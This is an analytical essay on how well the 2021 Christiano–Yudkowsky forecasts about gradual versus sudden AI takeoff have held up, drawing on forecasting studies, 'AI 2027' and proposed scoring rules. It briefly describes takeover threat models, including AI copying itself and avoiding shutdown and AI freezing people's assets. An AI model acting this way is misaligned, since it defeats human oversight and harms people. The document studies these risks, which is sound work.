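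### Investment and the price of chips

Christiano expected trillions of dollars a year for AI research before the critical period, along with huge growth in chip manufacturing, soaring prices for its inputs, and AI companies with enormous valuations based mostly on the hope of future profits. Yudkowsky said this scenario sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model, because he doubted regulators would let AI earn that much.

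Later in the conversation, he softened this by allowing that the world could end suddenly even if such investment came first. Heavy investment would therefore count against his view of the economy, but not against the idea of a threshold.

Much of the investment has arrived. Large technology companies together now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly on data centres and their equipment. The data centres serve customers as well as researchers.

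Christiano said that things would be crazy when Google alone was spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research. The first stage of his forecast came true, but the most distinctive part remains open because no company has reported spending that much on this.

Christiano's view clearly gave this outcome more probability, but it is impossible to say how much more, because Yudkowsky gave no number and was objecting to the whole picture, including trillions in revenue. The investment also supports a premise of the gradual view more than its conclusion. The spending has happened, but the two men disagree about whether it rules out a large improvement.

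His forecast about Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI, has gone badly so far. He thought the company sold its chips at about ten times cost because of its lead over competitors, and that it couldn't keep doing so. He expected computing to become cheaper and Nvidia's shares to do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI, and he was willing to use the chip manufacturer TSMC as the comparison. He admitted he had lost a similar bet over the previous year.

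According to Nvidia's financial reports, its gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products) was about 65% in the financial year ending in January 2022 and about 73% in the quarter ending in October 2025. Its prices therefore rose, on average, from nearly three times direct cost to nearly four times. Its shares also rose far more than TSMC's between September 2021 and the end of 2025. Christiano set no deadline, so the markup could still shrink.

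Yudkowsky made no competing forecast and said only that readers should be impressed if Christiano beat the market. He found Nvidia's lead "pretty un-Paul-ish", and later pointed out that TSMC, like Intel before it, also had an advantage even though competitors were investing billions. These leads are mild evidence against the idea that heavy competition stops anyone from getting far ahead. But a durable lead in making chips is very different from a sudden jump in what AI can do.

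### AI that speeds up AI research

Christiano expected AI to automate AI research gradually, before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky said that AI doing all of the research sounded like something that would happen after the end of the world, and so would not happen. He added that he didn't want to be very definite until he understood what Christiano meant.

This forecast bears on the threshold more directly than the others, because self-improvement is one place where Yudkowsky expects abrupt change. Christiano's measure was the combined output of people and AI, including the effect of every delay that people cause. If an AI helped researchers write papers twice as fast but the field moved no faster, that speedup wouldn't count. He allowed that he could be wrong if people refused to use AI for research and then suddenly changed their minds, in which case he thought a hard takeoff would be very likely.

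People have not refused, but it is unclear how much AI has helped. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, while Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up.

The companies may differ, and people also measure different things, such as the speed of coding and the speed of research. Suppose that coding takes up 40% of a research team's time and AI makes it twice as fast (both numbers are invented). The team now needs 80% of the time it did before, so its research goes only 1.25 times as fast. If experiments also have to wait for computing power, the gain is smaller still.

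Estimates of how much AI speeds up coding alone vary widely. Kokotajlo, who leads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, estimated in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI was making coding about twice as fast. A METR study had found a factor of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. An internal Anthropic survey in April 2026 gave an average factor of 4. Kokotajlo also drew on a private estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that AI had made AI research labour as a whole about 1.7 times as productive.

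The update suggests a simple model in which the gain, meaning the speed-up factor minus 1, grows exponentially. If the gain doubled every six months, a factor of 2 would become 3 after six months, 5 after a year and 9 after eighteen months. Estimates of the factor vary widely. A factor of 1.04 is a gain of 0.04, while a factor of 4 is a gain of 3, which is 75 times as large. Going from one to the other would take a little over six doublings, or about three years at this hypothetical pace. People who accept the same smooth curve could therefore disagree by years about when AI will do most of the coding.

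So far, events fit Christiano's forecast better. AI took over parts of the work over several years, and the world hasn't ended. But Yudkowsky expected the world to end before complete automation, not before partial automation, and complete automation hasn't happened. AI's contribution would also rise slowly on the way to a critical point, as long as each improvement still led to a smaller one. The evidence would be much stronger if research speed doubled two or three more times with clear intervals between the doublings, as Christiano described.

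### Coding assistants

Christiano predicted that there would be "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants", and that they would make coding much faster well before any catastrophe. He had guessed that Codex would be worth less than $10 million a year at first and that this value would then double annually. Yudkowsky expected Codex's abilities to jump at various points and competitors to imitate it.

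The general forecast came true, since programmers now use coding assistants widely and the assistants improved through many releases. But the predicted growth rate was far too low. Starting from $10 million in 2021 and doubling every year gives $160 million in 2025 and $320 million in 2026. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that its coding assistant, Claude Code, was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year six months after its general release. That rate, for one product from one company, was about six times what Christiano's curve gives for 2025.

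This counts slightly in Yudkowsky's favour. He had said that if he bet on a big jump in income anywhere, he would choose a lightly regulated field such as coding or romantic chatbots. But he didn't make the bet, and fast growth isn't necessarily abrupt. Income that rises from $10 million to $1 billion in four years multiplies by about 3.2 each year, and that growth could be smooth. Settling the question would require regular figures for the whole industry and a test of jumpiness that both sides accepted, which they never found.

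Christiano also predicted that, over the following ten years, developers would build powerful AI by training it mostly to imitate human behaviour over short stretches, then adjusting it with much smaller amounts of feedback on longer tasks. This was a good description of the chatbots that appeared soon afterwards, although developers have since greatly increased the amount of feedback training. He contrasted this approach with theorem proving working well, but language models built roughly as he expected went on to win Olympiad gold. Because Yudkowsky offered no rival account of training methods, the success of this forecast is stronger evidence about Christiano's knowledge of the field than about takeoff.

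### A year of 10% growth

Christiano forecast that world output would grow by 10% in a single year before any catastrophe, and the forecast is still unresolved. Yudkowsky thought such growth would be hard to achieve, and wanted to exclude a year in which the economy was only recovering from a pandemic.

World output is still growing by roughly 3% a year. Neither man predicted a year of 10% growth by 2026, so the absence of one is little evidence for either view over the other.

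Because Yudkowsky could win such a bet only at the very end, Christiano later suggested paying him once the end looked close enough to rule out four more years of fast growth. One possible trigger was a year of 50% growth straight after a year of less than 10%. He found this unsatisfying because the conditions were somewhat arbitrary and the payment would still come very late. But such a jump in growth would be evidence, short of extinction, for the threshold view.

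Yudkowsky made another forecast based on his belief that regulation holds back the ordinary economy. A reader of Christiano's discussion quoted Yudkowsky as guessing, very tentatively, that AI would kill everyone before companies commercialised self-driving cars. Waymo now sells rides in driverless cars in several American cities, so on a loose reading the guess was wrong. But the reader assumed Yudkowsky meant a car that can drive itself anywhere, which nobody sells yet. Elsewhere Yudkowsky had said that ten years would be long enough for many countries to approve self-driving cars, so even a clear failure would be better evidence about his timing than about a threshold.

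### The record of "AI 2027"

Kokotajlo's forecasts are the best evidence that people who fear catastrophe can still make detailed predictions. In April 2025 he, Scott Alexander and three others published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027 and soon becomes far more capable than people. In one of its two endings, AI kills almost everyone. The scenario includes many quantities and events that readers could check as the dates passed. Barnett, who complains that MIRI makes too few such predictions, had exempted Kokotajlo from that criticism before "AI 2027" appeared.

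*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's assessment of the first part of its own scenario, found that the quantities it could measure had advanced at about 65% of the scenario's pace. If that ratio held, a milestone two years into the scenario would take about three years to arrive.

Part of the shortfall came from a mistaken starting point. The authors wrote the scenario before a METR experiment found that AI was slowing experienced programmers down. They later decided that they had overestimated AI's help in early 2025, and that its help in late 2025 was about what they had originally imagined for the start of the year. AI Futures Project said that the true figure remained very uncertain and that they wished they had better estimates. A different estimate of AI's help could noticeably change the grade.

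Their forecasts have since moved later and then earlier. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which they published in December, put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the model behind "AI 2027" had, largely because they expected AI to help researchers less before that point. Three months later, in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the same milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

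Each forecast had a date and a reason, and the group lengthened its timelines when the evidence went against the scenario. It revised in both directions, as someone who follows the evidence should expect to do. This counts against the objection critics might raise, that so many revisions are a way of avoiding failure.

Kokotajlo's forecasts show that someone who expects rapid, deadly AI can still make near-term predictions, but they are a weaker defense of the threshold view. He expects fast change, but as a series of steps in which AI speeds up research by growing amounts, and he has said that he doesn't expect an especially sharp turn. He can forecast so much because of those intermediate steps. Someone who thinks AI will give little help with research until it suddenly gives a great deal can't copy his method. The 65% grade also doesn't test whether AI will be dangerous, because the scenario's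 worst events are in the part that nobody can grade yet.

### What so few forecasts can settle

Combining the 2021 forecasts into one likelihood ratio requires guesswork, because Yudkowsky gave no probabilities for the investment boom or the gradual automation of research. The Olympiad result favors Yudkowsky by a factor of 2. If the other two outcomes each favor Christiano by a factor of 1.5, Christiano is slightly ahead overall, by 2.25 to 2. If those factors are 1.2 instead, Yudkowsky is ahead by 2 to 1.44, and nobody can show that either guess is wrong.

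The forecasts also aren't independent. Faster AI progress than most people in 2021 expected would make Olympiad gold, heavy investment, profitable coding assistants and automated research all more likely, so counting them separately would partly count the same surprise several times. That surprise was about how soon AI would become capable, and someone with either view of takeoff could have foreseen it.

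One side also took most of the risk. Christiano said that he and Yudkowsky had looked for events that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that Christiano could also make some extremely surprising predictions, but they found no clean disagreement that would be settled before the end. When a reader suggested finding something to which Yudkowsky gave well over 50%, Yudkowsky replied that he could rarely be 75% confident of anything within five years unless it was obvious. He hoped to start with a few small bets and build up to a portfolio, but he and Christiano agreed on only one bet.

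## How to test both views fairly

A single bet can't show whether good near-term forecasters are also better judges of the long run. People who ask for near-term predictions often assume that they are, and old forecasts are little help in testing that assumption. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* looked at past forecasting exercises and found that many long-range forecasts were too vague to score. Few included probabilities, and most had no simple baseline method to compare them with.

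Forecasting skill may not even carry over from one subject to another. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews Kokotajlo's 2021 essay on what the world would look like in 2026. The essay's technical forecasts mostly held up, including its forecast that chatbots would turn into agents. Its political and cultural forecasts mostly failed. For example, it predicted that the internet would split into separate ideological networks, which did not happen.

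The demand for predictions can be a test of a person's judgment or of a theory, and the two need different evidence.

### Near-term accuracy and long-run risk

The best evidence about people is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which follows up a forecasting tournament the institute held from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were either experts on particular risks or superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-range questions. They made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, some for the next few years and some for the rest of the century. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

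Accuracy on those 38 questions had almost no correlation with how dangerous participants thought the century would be. The most accurate quarter were not consistently more or less worried than the least accurate quarter. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Individual forecasters in either group did no better than a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly.

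On AI, the two groups did differ. The table shows the probability that each gave to what actually happened.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI wins Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

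These four results would favor the experts by a factor of about 65 if they were independent. The real factor is much smaller, because rapid progress in language models made all four more likely. Still, two groups with the same overall accuracy can differ a lot in how accurately they forecast AI progress.

These results support part of the complaint that near-term questions favor gradual views. People can do well on a typical set of questions by expecting trends to continue, whatever they believe about the long-run outcome. But the results don't excuse a theory from making predictions. They show that general accuracy is a poor guide to who is right about long-run risk. The tournament's organisers had not chosen the 38 questions to test any particular theory of how a catastrophe would happen.

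### Sceptics and worried experts

In the institute's next study, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) looked for questions that would do more to settle the dispute. They brought together 11 people who doubted that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were worried. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and all the worried participants were experts. Over eight weeks in 2023, the participants read, argued and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried expert 31.

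Hardly anyone changed their mind. The sceptics' median estimate went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would make the sceptics more worried, because they wanted to see theoretical dangers demonstrated. Without one, the worried experts would become less worried, because AI would have improved for years without showing these abilities. Rosenberg and colleagues expected one of the top cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between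 the median pair. That figure is an average over the possible answers, so a surprising answer could close more.

Critics of the demand for predictions can point out that capable people searched for weeks and found that their disagreement had few consequences before 2030. Christiano had offered to bet on AI's near-term economic effects and its progress in many abilities, among other subjects, but these two were not strong cruxes. Supporters of the demand can reply that the worried experts named early results that would reassure them, so people who believe in catastrophe can still offer a test.

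The study is less direct evidence about whether AI progress will be abrupt. The two groups disagreed about how hard it would be to kill everyone, how well society would respond, and when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, for which their median dates were 2045 and 2450. People could agree on all of that and still disagree about whether AI has a threshold.

### What the expert panel has shown

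The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a longer project that the institute began in June 2025. It repeatedly surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public about AI. In the first results, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These problems are among the most famous open problems in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of them.

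AI met or nearly met other forecasts even sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the panel's views on the possibility that AI would speed up its own development. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. An OpenAI model scored 33% soon after the survey. One reader pointed out that the model had solved five of only 15 problems, and that earlier models had already solved three between them. In the spring of 2026 the median expert expected AI to complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% success by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR reported that a model had reached 3.1 hours.

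Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared many such forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public had predicted much slower progress than occurred, AI experts somewhat slower, and the leaders of AI companies slightly faster. People who expect little change therefore don't always do better on near-term questions about AI. But the forecasters who expected slower progress would have been wrong whether it followed a steep, smooth curve or came in a jump.

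The surprises changed the panel's long-run views only modestly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale twice, nine months apart. The experts' average rose by 0.20 points and the superforecasters' by 0.39. The changes may be small because the panellists are stubborn, or because they reasonably think that test scores are weak evidence of AI's effect on society.

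In another survey of the panel, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 was slow, and 10% if it was rapid. For these experts, the speed of progress by 2030 is useful evidence about danger. But it does little to help us choose between the gradual and threshold views, because AI could reach the rapid scenario by steady growth or by a jump.

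### Conditional trees

A conditional tree extends this kind of forecast to several events. It starts from the outcome people care about and works backwards to earlier events that would make it more or less likely. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested the method on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee gave a probability of extinction, named plausible events that would change it substantially, and said what the new probability would be. By default, the interviewers then moved to a later date and asked what would change the probability again, which produced a path of increasingly strong warning signs.

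The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions. They then asked eight superforecasters how likely each event was and how much it would change their estimates of extinction risk. From this they calculated each question's value of information, which measures how much a person expects the answer to change their mind.

Suppose someone puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10% (all numbers here are invented). She gives a certain event a 20% chance and would raise her estimate to 30% if it happens. If it doesn't, her estimate has to fall to 5%, because the average of her possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must be 10%. The expected size of her change is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5, or 8 percentage points. A more dramatic event might raise her estimate to 60%, but if she gives it only a 1% chance, the expected size of her change is about 1 point, so the less dramatic event makes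 a much better question.

McCaslin and colleagues compared some of their questions with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Among questions that would be answered by 2030, theirs were nine times as informative on average. The most informative of these asked whether AI systems would seriously restrict people's lives, for example through an asset freeze affecting at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year. Its answer would resolve about 3.6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty about extinction, compared with 0.28% for the best platform question. The most informative question overall, at 6.3%, asked whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 without an effective response.

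So people who complain that near-term questions reveal little have often asked the wrong ones. But even the best questions left more than 90% of the uncertainty unresolved, and the strongest signs were themselves disasters. The ratings are also rough, since they came from eight people who spent no more than a minute on each question.

A tree can also show where two people disagree. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests filling in another person's tree with one's own probabilities. If the two people still reach different answers, they disagree about how likely the events are or how much each one matters. If they reach the same answer, they had probably been considering different events.

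The links in a tree don't have to be causal. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of a forecast that the economy will do badly if the Democrats win an election. The forecast might be correct only because a bad economy helps them win. Similarly, fierce competition between AI companies might cause both rapid progress and poor safety, so rapid progress could be a good warning sign even if slowing it down did little to reduce the risk. To study the difference between predictive and causal links, researchers at the institute are using a strategy game that they can replay from the same position with one thing changed.

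### Rules for a fair test

Before the test, both sides should write down a probability for every question, and afterwards they should score only the questions where their probabilities differ. Otherwise, one side's record can look impressive because of forecasts that both sides shared, just as slow-moving quantities made the simple rules look impressive in the 2022 tournament.

Each side should also give the probability of a trend break, because a single best guess can hide it. In early 2025, Todd wasn't sure whether AI would stay on the faster trend that had begun in 2024 or return to the older one, and he often chose a number halfway between them. Suppose the old trend leads to a score of 20 and the new one to 60. Someone who thinks the two equally likely expects a score far from 40, but their average forecast is 40, the same as that of someone who is nearly sure the score will be 40.

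Supporters of the threshold view should propose signs to look for that follow from their own mechanism. If they leave all the questions to their opponents, they will only be able to answer that nothing much should happen yet. They could forecast how much each improvement in AI will help produce the next one, or when a modest gain in general ability will open up many new kinds of work. The panel's survey on AI research covered coding scores, junior hiring, company valuations and data centres, but someone who believes in a threshold could accept almost any answer to its questions.

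Both sides need to agree on the exact measure and how to read the results. In 2025 the panel's average expert predicted that 23% of panellists would say in 2030 that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, and corrected it after readers objected. The figure is a predicted share of panellists, not a probability, since a forecaster could be 99% sure that 23% would choose that scenario.

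Both sides should also agree in advance on what would excuse a failed prediction. If a chip shortage would cancel the test, they should say how severe it must be. A condition named beforehand is part of the theory being tested, but people can find an explanation for almost any failure after the event.

One surprise shouldn't decide between the two views, so the test needs many questions, probably dozens if the two sides' probabilities are as close as the 4% and 12% in Christiano's example. The questions should also cover different mechanisms, so they don't all depend on progress in language models.

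Finally, the two sides should say which results would not favor either view. Three uneventful years might seem to confirm gradual progress, but they could also fit a late threshold. If both sides gave such a period the same probability, it does not support one view over the other.

### An example using research speed

Suppose AI already makes a laboratory's research 1.5 times as fast as it would otherwise be, and the two sides agree to track this factor for three years. All the probabilities below are illustrative. An outside evaluator measures the factor every three months, using one agreed method because published estimates of the speed-up in 2026 differ so widely. Measuring only once a year could make the series of quick doublings that Christiano described look like a jump.

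If the gradual view is right, the factor should pass through intermediate values as it rises, whereas under the threshold view it should change little and then jump past them. The two sides agree to count any reading from 2 up to 6 as intermediate, and they start from odds of 2 to 1 in favor of the gradual view.

| Record after three years | Probability on gradual view | Probability on threshold view | New odds for gradual view | Credence in gradual view |
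|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps: the factor reaches 6 after at least two intermediate readings | 50% | 20% | 5 to 1 | 83% |
| Jump: the factor reaches 6 after one intermediate reading or none | 5% | 35% | 2 to 7 | 22% |
| Uneventful: the factor never reaches 6 | 45% | 45% | 2 to 1 | 67% |

Readings of 1.5, 1.9, 2.6, 3.5, 4.8 and 6.5 would count as steps and multiply the odds in favor of the gradual view by 50/20, or 2.5. Steps still have a 20% chance under the threshold view, because a threshold might lie beyond the point where research goes six times as fast. Readings of 1.5, 1.6, 1.6, 1.7 and 9 would count as a jump and multiply the same odds by 5/35, or 1/7. A jump has a 5% chance under the gradual view because, as Christiano allowed, people might refuse to use AI for research and then suddenly change their minds.

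Both sides gave the uneventful record a 45% chance, so it doesn't change the odds between their views. If the threshold view's supporter had given it 60%, the same three years would have reduced the odds to 1.5 to 1. She has to choose her figure before the results are in. Whichever view is true, the test has a 45% chance of ending this way, though we may still learn something from it about how fast AI is improving.

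If a jump might kill everyone, the calculation must also include the chance of surviving it. Suppose the threshold view implies that people survive only half of the jumps it predicts, while the gradual view implies that they survive all of them. The chance that a jump happens and someone survives to observe it is then 17.5% on the threshold view and 5% on the gradual view. Survivors who saw a jump should update to odds of 4 to 7 for the gradual view, a credence of about 36%.

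### When no early test exists

Some versions of the threshold view may predict the same things as the gradual view until it is too late. People then have to judge the arguments for a mechanism directly, for example by asking whether human evolution is a good guide to AI development. In the 2023 study, the worried experts gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help with forecasting. One reader suggested that this difference had little to do with temperament, because anyone who predicts a departure from precedent needs a longer argument. Another reader accepted this but replied that long arguments about the future are still usually wrong, and that failing to persuade careful forecasters is a bad sign.

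*Improving judgments of existential risk* (Tetlock and two colleagues, 2022) proposed scoring people on how well they predict other forecasters' judgments, such as how revealing a question is or how much a policy would reduce a risk. Researchers can calculate these scores long before the outcome is known, which makes them a partial substitute for waiting. The scores can show whether someone understands the other side, but a whole group can agree and be wrong. In the 2023 study, one of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds.

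People should also be less confident in a conclusion if the argument for it is untested. Suppose an argument would justify 90% credence in a threshold if it were sound, and someone would have 20% credence if it were not. If she thinks the argument has an even chance of being sound, her credence should be 55%. To reach 85%, she would need to be about 93% sure that the argument was sound. The same calculation applies to someone who is confident that there is no threshold.

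People can often make decisions without settling the question. Suppose a safety measure costs 1 unit and would halve the risk of a catastrophe that costs 200 (invented figures again). The measure is worthwhile if the risk is above 1%. The panel's median expert puts the risk at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, and so should support the measure either way. The sceptics in the 2023 study put the risk at 0.12% and so should not support it, which means their disagreement with the worried experts still matters.

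The choice between the gradual and threshold views matters most for plans that depend on warning signs. A laboratory's plan to strengthen its safeguards once research speeds up noticeably may work well if progress is gradual but fail completely if there is a jump. Someone who is 67% confident in the gradual view would be accepting up to a one in three chance of no warning. Safeguards put in place before the speed-up avoid that risk, although the laboratory may pay for them years before it needs them.
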